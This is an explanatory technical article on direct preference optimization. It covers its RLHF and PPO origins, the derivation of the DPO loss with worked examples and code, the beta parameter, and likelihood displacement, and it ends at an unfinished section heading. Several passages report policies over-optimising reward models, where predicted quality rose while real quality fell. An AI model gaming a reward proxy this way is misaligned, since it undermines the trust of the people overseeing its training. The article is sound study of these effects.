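# Direct preference optimization and its extension beyond human preference labels

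## How language models were trained on human comparisons before DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Human labellers supplied the first labels, but the training procedure uses only the order of the two answers, which can also come from another AI model, the model being trained, knowledge of which systems wrote the answers, or a program that checks them against a correct result.

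DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. DPO keeps RLHF's data and mathematical objective but changes how the model is trained on that data to meet the objective.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives each possible action a probability is called a policy. A language model is a policy because it gives every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ some probability $\pi(y \mid x)$.

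The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. Each further token adds a negative number or zero, so a long answer has a low log-probability even if it is good.

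### Why compare answers at all

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which is different from answering a question well. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them through training that raises the log-probability of each token in those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT.

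Training a model to imitate human demonstrations has limits. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who trained models to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that the imitation loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. It also trains the model to imitate every demonstration in the data, including the sloppy ones. Rafailov and colleagues give an example of the same problem. If half of all people believe a misconception, a good model should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers.

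Writing an ideal answer takes skill and time. Picking the better of two is often quicker, and people can recognise an answer that is better than any they would have written. The summarisation results of Stiennon and colleagues support this. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated human summaries. The models trained on comparisons also wrote longer summaries, and at 6.7 billion parameters the researchers attributed about a third of the gap to length.

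### From a comparison to a reward

One of the posts in that dataset comes from a man of 20 who has his first ever date the next day. The two of them will cycle to the beach, he is nervous, and he would like some tips. Consider two summaries of it:

- **Summary A** mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and what to do.
- **Summary B** mentions a first ever date tomorrow and the bicycle ride to the beach, says he is nervous and excited, and asks for tips.

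A actually came from a model after SFT, and B from a model after the full RLHF procedure. For this illustration, we assume both are samples from the SFT model, where most comparison data starts out.

The first stage of RLHF is the supervised fine-tuning already described. In the second, a labeller reads the post and both summaries and picks one. If the labeller picks summary B, then the post, B and the rejected summary A form a preference pair, usually written $(x, y_w, y_l)$, with $w$ for the winner and $l$ for the loser.

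Another labeller might well have picked A. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened them and gave them detailed instructions, and these people still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. So a theory of how labels arise has to allow for chance. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

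$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If B has a reward of 1.5 and A a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1 and a labeller should pick B with probability 0.73. With equal rewards the choice is a coin toss, and with a difference of 3 it is 95% certain. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing at all, because the model contains only the difference. (This looks like a technicality, but the derivation of DPO depends on it.)

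Nobody can observe the hidden rewards, so RLHF estimates them with a second network, the reward model. Developers typically take a copy of the SFT model and swap its output layer, which normally produces token probabilities, for one that produces a single number. They then train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

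where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the pairs. With the rewards above, the pair in which B won contributes a loss of 0.31. Had the labeller picked A, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed the two rewards towards each other and eventually past each other.

To collect more comparisons from each labeller, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The resulting reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 70% of those made by other labellers. Both figures are close to the 73% rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

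### From a reward to a better policy

The third stage trains the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly, though with a brake. The objective is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Beta sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Suppose beta is 0.1 and training has made summary B twenty times as probable as it was under the reference model. The log of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3, which reduces B's reward from 1.5 to 1.2.

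The penalty is needed because the reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with progressively weaker penalties and had labellers judge the resulting summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation the predicted quality kept rising while the actual quality fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences. The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and also discourages the policy from producing only a few stock answers.

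Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise this objective directly, because the policy generates answers by sampling discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass through the sampling. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, and the usual algorithm in these years was proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. In RLHF, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the critic, predicts the remaining reward at each token. The difference between the reward an answer received and the critic's prediction is the advantage, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. PPO reuses each batch for several updates before the policy generates a new one, but it removes the incentive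 to move any token's probability more than, say, 20% from its value when the batch was generated.

That 20% limit, known as clipping, is separate from the KL penalty. Clipping restrains how far each update moves the policy from its previous version, while the penalty depends on the policy's total distance from the reference model. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1. The policy scored 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no restraint on updates.

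### What it cost

In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, RLHF worked well enough that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This success was hard to repeat outside a large laboratory.

Memory was the most obvious obstacle. Standard PPO keeps four models loaded: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Two of these are being trained, which takes far more memory than running them. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimated that full PPO on Llama 7B, a small open model of the time, would need about 220 gigabytes of graphics memory even when handling one example at a time. The best widely available processors had 80. The Microsoft team extrapolated the figure because it judged that the full version would take too many resources to run. Its alternative used LoRA,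 which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and fitted into 68 gigabytes. But this setup still took 18.75 seconds per example, more than 17 of which were spent running the models rather than updating them.

Sampling is also slow because each update changes the policy, so the next batch of answers can't be generated until the update finishes, however much hardware is available. Stiennon and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, in addition to thousands of hours of labelling.

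Ouyang and colleagues called the added computation modest, and for OpenAI it was. Reinforcement learning for their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. But that was also about twelve times as much as the SFT stage, and a university group that had downloaded a pretrained model had done no pretraining that would make it look small. The critic still requires a lot of computation. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that updating it takes 151 seconds per training step in one current setup, compared with 160 for the policy.

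PPO training was also unstable. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) examined PPO's components and described runs in which the training loss settled and the reward kept climbing, yet neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers to be any better. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model overrated, and its text had become longer and more predictable. Because the loss and reward curves didn't reveal the problem, Zheng and colleagues recommended tracking answer length and KL divergence instead. They also developed a more stable variant, PPO-max. Santacroce and colleagues met a related failure on questions from the Stack Exchange forums, where models trained with PPO often learned to repeat their answers, and several attempts to fix this in standard PPO failed. A small group could fix such problems after enough failed runs, each as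 expensive as a successful one.

### An earlier way around reinforcement learning

In May 2023, the same month as DPO, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) at Google published *SLiC-HF*, short for sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the field, counts it as the first modern method to train a policy on preferences directly. Its loss has two terms:

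$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\mathrm{target}} \mid x)$$

The first term falls to zero once the log-probability of the chosen answer exceeds that of the rejected one by a fixed amount $\delta$, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. If the chosen summary has a log-probability of −45 and the rejected one −40, the term equals 6, and training raises the first and lowers the second until the chosen summary leads by 1. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, trains the model to imitate a target answer, which keeps it close to its SFT starting point without a reference copy in memory. Training holds one model in memory instead of the four that PPO uses.

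Zhao and colleagues tried the loss on the same Reddit summaries. In the simplest version, they applied it directly to the human preference pairs. In another, the SFT model generated eight summaries per post, and a ranking model trained on the human comparisons sorted them into new pairs. A ranking model also scored the results, and it rated the SFT model's summaries above the human-written ones 45% of the time. Further training to imitate only the chosen summaries raised this to 52%, while SLiC-HF on the original pairs reached 83%, so most of the gain came from also using the rejected summaries. The version with newly generated summaries reached 86%, but the ranking model that scored it had also ranked its training pairs.

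The human evaluation is better evidence. Raters preferred summaries from a 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model to those from Stiennon and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter PPO model, 66% to 34%. The SLiC-HF summaries were slightly longer, and at equal length the two models did about equally well, which is still a respectable result for a model about an eighth the size. Summaries from the raw-pairs version kept getting longer as training continued, so Zhao and colleagues had to use the ranking model to choose a stopping point. They also noted briefly that the method works the same way whether the feedback comes from a person or an AI.

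SLiC-HF did not catch on, and Lambert declines to name a single cause. It did have a theoretical limitation. The fixed lead of 1 and the imitation term are sensible engineering choices, but they do not follow from the RLHF objective, so a low loss does not guarantee that the policy best trades reward against KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues started from that objective and asked whether preference pairs alone could yield the policy that maximises expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence, without a separate reward model or the sampling loop.

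## From reinforcement learning objective to classification loss

The policy that maximises expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence has an exact formula, which researchers knew before DPO. Nobody could compute it for a language model, because it contains a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substituted the result into the loss that normally trains a reward model. The sum cancels, which leaves a loss that trains the policy on preference pairs by ordinary gradient descent.

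### The best policy for a given reward

The derivation begins with the RLHF objective and any reward function $r$.

Step 1. Put the reward and the penalty under one average. The KL divergence, like the expected reward, is an average over answers sampled from the policy, so the two combine:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

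Step 2. Rewrite the maximum as a minimum with a single logarithm. Dividing by $-\beta$ does not change which policy is best as long as beta is positive. It only turns the highest value into the lowest. The reward term becomes $r/\beta$, which equals $\log \exp(r/\beta)$ and can therefore move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

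The denominator is the reference model's probability for an answer times a factor that grows with the answer's reward.

Step 3. Make the denominator a proper distribution. Its values do not add up to 1, but dividing each of them by their total fixes that. The total is the partition function:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

With $q$ for the normalised distribution, the expression to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) - \log Z(x)$, averaged over prompts. The $\log Z(x)$ term compensates for dividing by $Z(x)$ to normalise. It does not depend on the policy, so it does not affect which policy is optimal.

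Step 4. Read off the minimum. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $q$ itself:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

This assumes that the policy is free to take any shape, including exactly that of $q$.

A prompt with only three possible answers makes the formula concrete. With beta set to 1:

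| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward) | 0.500 | 0.815 | 1.478 |
| Optimal probability | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Log of optimal over reference probability | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 |

The third row sums to $Z = 2.793$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the fourth row. Answer 3 goes from the least probable to the most probable. Answer 2 becomes slightly less probable, even though its reward is higher than answer 1's, because an answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z$, here 1.027.

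The optimal policy scores higher than the obvious alternatives. Its expected reward is 1.350 and its KL penalty is 0.323, which leaves 1.027. The unchanged reference model has an expected reward of 0.7 and no penalty. A policy that always gives answer 3 gets the full reward of 2, but its penalty of 1.609 leaves only 0.391.

Without the penalty, always giving answer 3 would be the best policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that this collapse onto the top answer would happen even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration. They interpreted the closed-form optimum as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. On this reading, choosing the target distribution and approximating it are separate problems.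 PPO approximates the target by sampling and scoring answers, while DPO approximates the same target from comparisons.

Approximation is necessary because $Z$ is a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues noted that even estimating $Z$ takes a lot of computation, so a developer who already has a reward model still cannot simply insert it into the formula.

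### From the policy back to the reward

Step 5. Solve for the reward. Every factor in the closed form is positive, so it is safe to take logarithms of both sides. Rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the three-answer example, adding $\log Z = 1.027$ to the log-ratios in the last row gives back the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Without $Z$, all three rewards would be off by 1.027, but the differences between neighbouring answers would still be exactly 1.

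The term $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is the implicit reward. Any policy has one, even a policy trained without a reward, and the policy maximizes the RLHF objective when this term is used as the reward function. This is why the DPO paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

Step 6. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it:

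$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

$Z$ cancels because the two answers share a prompt. It would not cancel if we scored a single answer or compared answers to different prompts. It also cancels for rankings of several answers to one prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues gave a version of the loss for this case using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, practitioners use this version far less than the pairwise one.

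Step 7. Train. Nobody has the optimal policy $\pi^*$, so a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ takes its place, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reward models learn by the same principle of maximum likelihood. With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward of the policy in training, the resulting loss has the same form as theirs:

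$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a classifier with two categories. Here the classifier predicts which of two answers the labeller chose, and its loss is minus the log of the probability it assigned to the actual choice. RLHF computes that probability from the reward model's scores, while DPO computes it from the policy's own log-ratios.

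Ordinary gradient descent can minimise this loss because both answers are fixed text in a dataset, so the loss involves no sampling. The policy only has to compute the probability of each answer, which varies smoothly with the weights.

### One pair, before and after

Of the two summaries of the post about the first date, the labeller picked B, which mentions the bicycle ride and the nerves. Suppose the reference model gives B a log-probability of −42 and A one of −47, and that beta is 0.1.

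At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model. Both log-ratios are zero, so both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Every pair in the dataset starts at this value, regardless of how the reference model ranks the two answers. In this example, the reference model already assigns B about 150 times the probability of A, but this does not lower the initial loss.

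After some training, B has risen to −40 and A has fallen to −50:

| | Reference log-probability | Policy log-probability | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary B (chosen) | −42 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Summary A (rejected) | −47 | −50 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin, the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, is 0.5. Under the policy's implicit rewards, B now has a 62% chance of winning the comparison, and the loss has fallen to 0.474. The policy is about seven times as likely to generate B as before and about a twentieth as likely to generate A.

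The margin measures how the policy has changed relative to the reference model, not its final ranking of the answers, so a policy can have a positive margin and still assign the rejected answer a higher probability. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this gap to DPO's derivation.

### What each update does

The gradient of the loss shows how training changes the weights. Write $u$ for the margin. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so its terms vanish when differentiating the margin, and the chain rule gives

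$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

(An appendix to the DPO paper prints the difference inside $\sigma$ the other way round. The version here, from the paper's main text, is the right one.)

Gradient descent moves against this gradient. The bracket on the right therefore pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, and the factor in front of it sets how hard. That factor equals the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the wrong outcome:

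| Margin | Loss | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

A pair that the policy ranks badly gets almost the full gradient weight. Once the margin reaches 3, the weight is less than 5% of its maximum, and training concentrates on other pairs.

The weight is also the only place where the reference model enters the gradient. Without it, the gradient raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's with constant weight, however far the policy has already moved. A log-probability has no lower bound, so the rejected answer's can keep falling indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried essentially this version, under the name "unlikelihood". In the two samples the paper prints, summaries of Reddit posts begin with a few sensible words and then repeat the word "when" hundreds of times.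 The researchers found the outputs generally meaningless, so they left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons. They attributed the failure to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities.

The DPO update applies one weight to a whole answer. If summary A loses because of a single bad phrase, the update pushes down every token in it with that same weight, including the tokens that were fine. The implicit reward, however, can be split by token, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, each with its own log-ratio. The original derivation treats the full answer as one action. *From r to Q* (2024) derives DPO again with each token as a separate action, and proves that the method can still fit any reward function in the corresponding step-by-step version of the Bradley-Terry model.

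### Whether the rewriting restricts the reward

A reward model can output any number for any answer, but an implicit reward cannot be positive for every answer at once. Probabilities add up to 1, so no policy can make all answers more probable than the reference model does. This limit raises the worry that DPO can learn only some of the preferences that a separate reward model could.

Rafailov and colleagues answered it by sorting reward functions into equivalence classes. Two reward functions belong to the same class if their difference depends only on the prompt. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three answers to a prompt are equivalent to rewards of 10, 11 and 12. Equivalent rewards produce the same Bradley-Terry probabilities, so we can't distinguish them using comparisons. We don't need to distinguish them for the RLHF objective, because they also lead to the same optimal policy.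 Adding 10 to every reward multiplies both $\exp(r/\beta)$ and $Z$ by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

Their Theorem 1 then establishes that every equivalence class contains a reward of the form

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

for some policy $\pi$. The proof is short. Take any reward in the class and subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$ from it. That amount depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class, and by the equation in step 5 it is exactly the implicit reward of the optimal policy. In the three-answer example, the rewards 0, 1, 2 and the rewards 10, 11, 12 both turn into −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973.

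Each class also has only one such member. Suppose two policies had implicit rewards that differed by an amount $f(x)$. Then, for each prompt $x$, one policy's probabilities would equal the other's multiplied by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so that factor must be 1 and $f(x)$ must be 0. Reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which developers often remove by normalising the scores. DPO's form of the reward fixes this offset automatically.

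The theorem's stated assumptions are mild. Beta must be positive, and the reference model must give every answer a probability above zero, which a language model does in principle because its output layer gives every token a nonzero probability. The phrase "for some policy" adds a much stronger assumption, that the policy can assign any probabilities to answers, as if it were a table with a separate entry for each combination of prompt and answer. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call this the tabular assumption and point out that a real network has far fewer weights than such a table has entries. They show that DPO with ideal data finds the same policy as RLHF if the network can express the true reward as an implicit reward, but that this is not guaranteed otherwise.

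Theorem 1 concerns only which rewards DPO can represent. Whether training finds the right one from a finite set of noisy comparisons depends on the data.

### In code

The loss takes four lines in PyTorch, the most common software library for training neural networks:

```python
policy_gap = policy_chosen_logp - policy_rejected_logp
reference_gap = ref_chosen_logp - ref_rejected_logp
margin = beta * (policy_gap - reference_gap)
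loss = -F.logsigmoid(margin).mean()
```

For the pair of summaries, the policy gap is 10, the reference gap is 5, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. Each log-probability is a sum over the tokens of the answer, excluding the prompt. A training step runs the policy on a batch of chosen and rejected answers, computes this loss and updates the weights, without generating any text.

The developer first has to pick a reference model, ideally the SFT model that generated the answers in the dataset. Public datasets often come without that model. In such cases, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned another model to imitate the chosen answers, then used the result as both the reference and the starting point for DPO training. This makes the answers in the dataset more probable under the model, though it cannot recover the distribution they came from.

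The reference model and the pairs don't change during training, so the reference log-probabilities are constants. A developer can compute them once, store them with the data and remove the reference model from memory before training begins. This leaves only the policy in memory, whereas PPO uses four models. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, cached the log-probabilities this way and also ran the chosen and rejected answers through the policy separately to save more memory. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same kind of cache. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, estimates that caching saves about half of peak memory.

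Caching works only while the data and the reference model stay fixed. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of a widely used open-source library, lists caching as an option that is off by default. The library does not allow caching with streamed data or with variants that update the reference model during training. The trainer also logs the average implicit rewards and margins during training, along with an "accuracy", the share of pairs with a positive margin.

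Although DPO's code is simple, the method did not work immediately for everyone. Lambert recalls that it took until about the autumn of 2023 for people to find the right data and settings, above all surprisingly low learning rates, which set the size of each update. Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of one in a million with 64 pairs per batch, and Hugging Face's library still uses that rate by default.

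### What beta controls

DPO's loss contains no KL term, but beta still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. The larger beta is, the less the policy has to move to reach a given margin. Suppose 73% of labellers prefer summary B to summary A. The loss over all their labels is lowest when the margin is 1, because $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73. With a beta of 0.1, a margin of 1 requires a difference of 10 between the two log-ratios, so the odds of B against A have to grow by a factor of about 22,000. With a beta of 0.5, the difference is 2 and the factor is 7.4.

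(Most datasets hold one label per pair, in which case no finite margin is the best one and the loss keeps rewarding a larger gap. The weight slows the movement without ever quite stopping it.)

Beta also multiplies the gradient, so a higher beta pushes the policy harder at the first step. But the push also fades sooner, so the policy doesn't necessarily move further overall. With a beta of 0.5, the same movement as in the worked example would already give a margin of 2.5 and reduce the weight on the pair to 0.08, compared with 0.38 in the example.

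Rafailov and colleagues set beta to 0.1 in most experiments and 0.5 for the Reddit summaries, with almost no tuning. Lambert warns that a very large beta leaves the policy barely changed, while a small one allows it to over-optimise. He describes the KL distance in DPO as static, because the dataset and a beta chosen in advance determine the solution that training moves toward. Reinforcement learning measures this distance on newly generated answers during training, and some systems adjust the penalty in response.

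Values of beta from different projects are not always comparable. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute, lists a beta of 5, fifty times the usual default. But its version of the loss divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, which makes the log-ratios much smaller. For answers of 300 tokens, a beta of 5 in this version is equivalent to about 0.017 in the ordinary loss. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts an ordinary beta of 0.05 by multiplying it by the typical answer length in the training data, which gave a beta of about 18 on a dataset where that length was 364.5 tokens. The two versions of the loss agree when all answers have the typical length. Otherwise, the normalised version gives each token in a short answer more influence than each token in a long one.

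### Where the ordering comes from

The four lines of code take log-probabilities as inputs, and the label only determines which answer is called chosen. The policy's implicit reward therefore approximates what a crowd of labellers prefers if the crowd chooses the answers, or whatever a computer program measures if the program chooses them. Lambert states that the method needs feedback data, but that the feedback need not be human.

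This was already true of the first experiment in the DPO paper, in which a small model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Rafailov and colleagues had the SFT model write four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, each a few tokens long, and formed all six possible pairs from each four. A ready-made sentiment classifier, not a person, then scored the continuations, and the more positive one in each pair became the chosen answer. Because the higher score always won, the labels lacked the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, but DPO still learned the task from these 150,000 pairs.

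## Where the derivation's assumptions fail, and the repairs

DPO worked on the film-review labels even though they lacked the randomness its derivation assumes, but other failures do more damage. Training can make the chosen answer less probable, and labels that always favor the same answer in a pair can cancel the effect of the KL penalty. If the network cannot represent the best policy, training can even leave it worse than it started.

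### When the chosen answer becomes less probable

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, and very different updates can produce the same margin. The table shows the log-probabilities of the two summaries of the post about the first date, with beta at 0.1:

| | Summary B (chosen) | Summary A (rejected) | Implicit rewards of B and A | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −42 | −47 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
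| Healthy update | −40 | −50 | +0.2 and −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Both answers fall | −45 | −55 | −0.3 and −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

After the update in the last row, the policy writes summary B about a twentieth as often as the reference model does. Probabilities add up to 1, so other answers must have gained the probability that A and B lost, and the preference pair does not determine which ones.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Earlier researchers had blamed limited model capacity, long answers or interference between training examples. To rule out length and interference, Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-token answers, which asked the model whether it agreed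 with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained.

The explanation lies in the model's last layer, which stores a vector for each token. A token's score is the inner product of its vector with the hidden state, the network's internal representation of the text so far. A DPO update moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, the first for how negative a word is and the second for how ordinary it is:

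| Token | Vector | Change in score after one step along (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 |

The direction (−1, 1) is "No" minus "Never". "No" gains 2 on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains the most. "Never" is the more negative word of the two, so moving away from it also means moving towards "Yes". (These numbers are invented, and real training also changes the token vectors.)

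For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. Let $h_w$ be the sum of the hidden states over the chosen answer and $h_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The score is

$$\langle h_w, h_l \rangle - \lVert h_w \rVert^2$$

and a high value predicts more displacement. They tested it on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-labelled preference pairs, by training on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the score, the more the chosen answers' log-probability fell, and with the lowest scores it rose. The edit distance between the answers, which an earlier paper had proposed as a warning sign, predicted almost nothing.

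Their most worrying experiment used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a refusal was preferred to a non-refusal. If both or neither refused, a reward model chose the preferred answer. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, much like "No" and "Never". DPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

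Displacement is often harmless, though. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many projects where the chosen answers also became less probable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect some decline in their probability. If the reference model has learned to imitate the chosen answers, those answers are roughly samples from it, so their average log-ratio is about $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. In the paper's summarisation experiments, quality first rose as this average fell, then declined as it fell further.

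### Holding the chosen answer up

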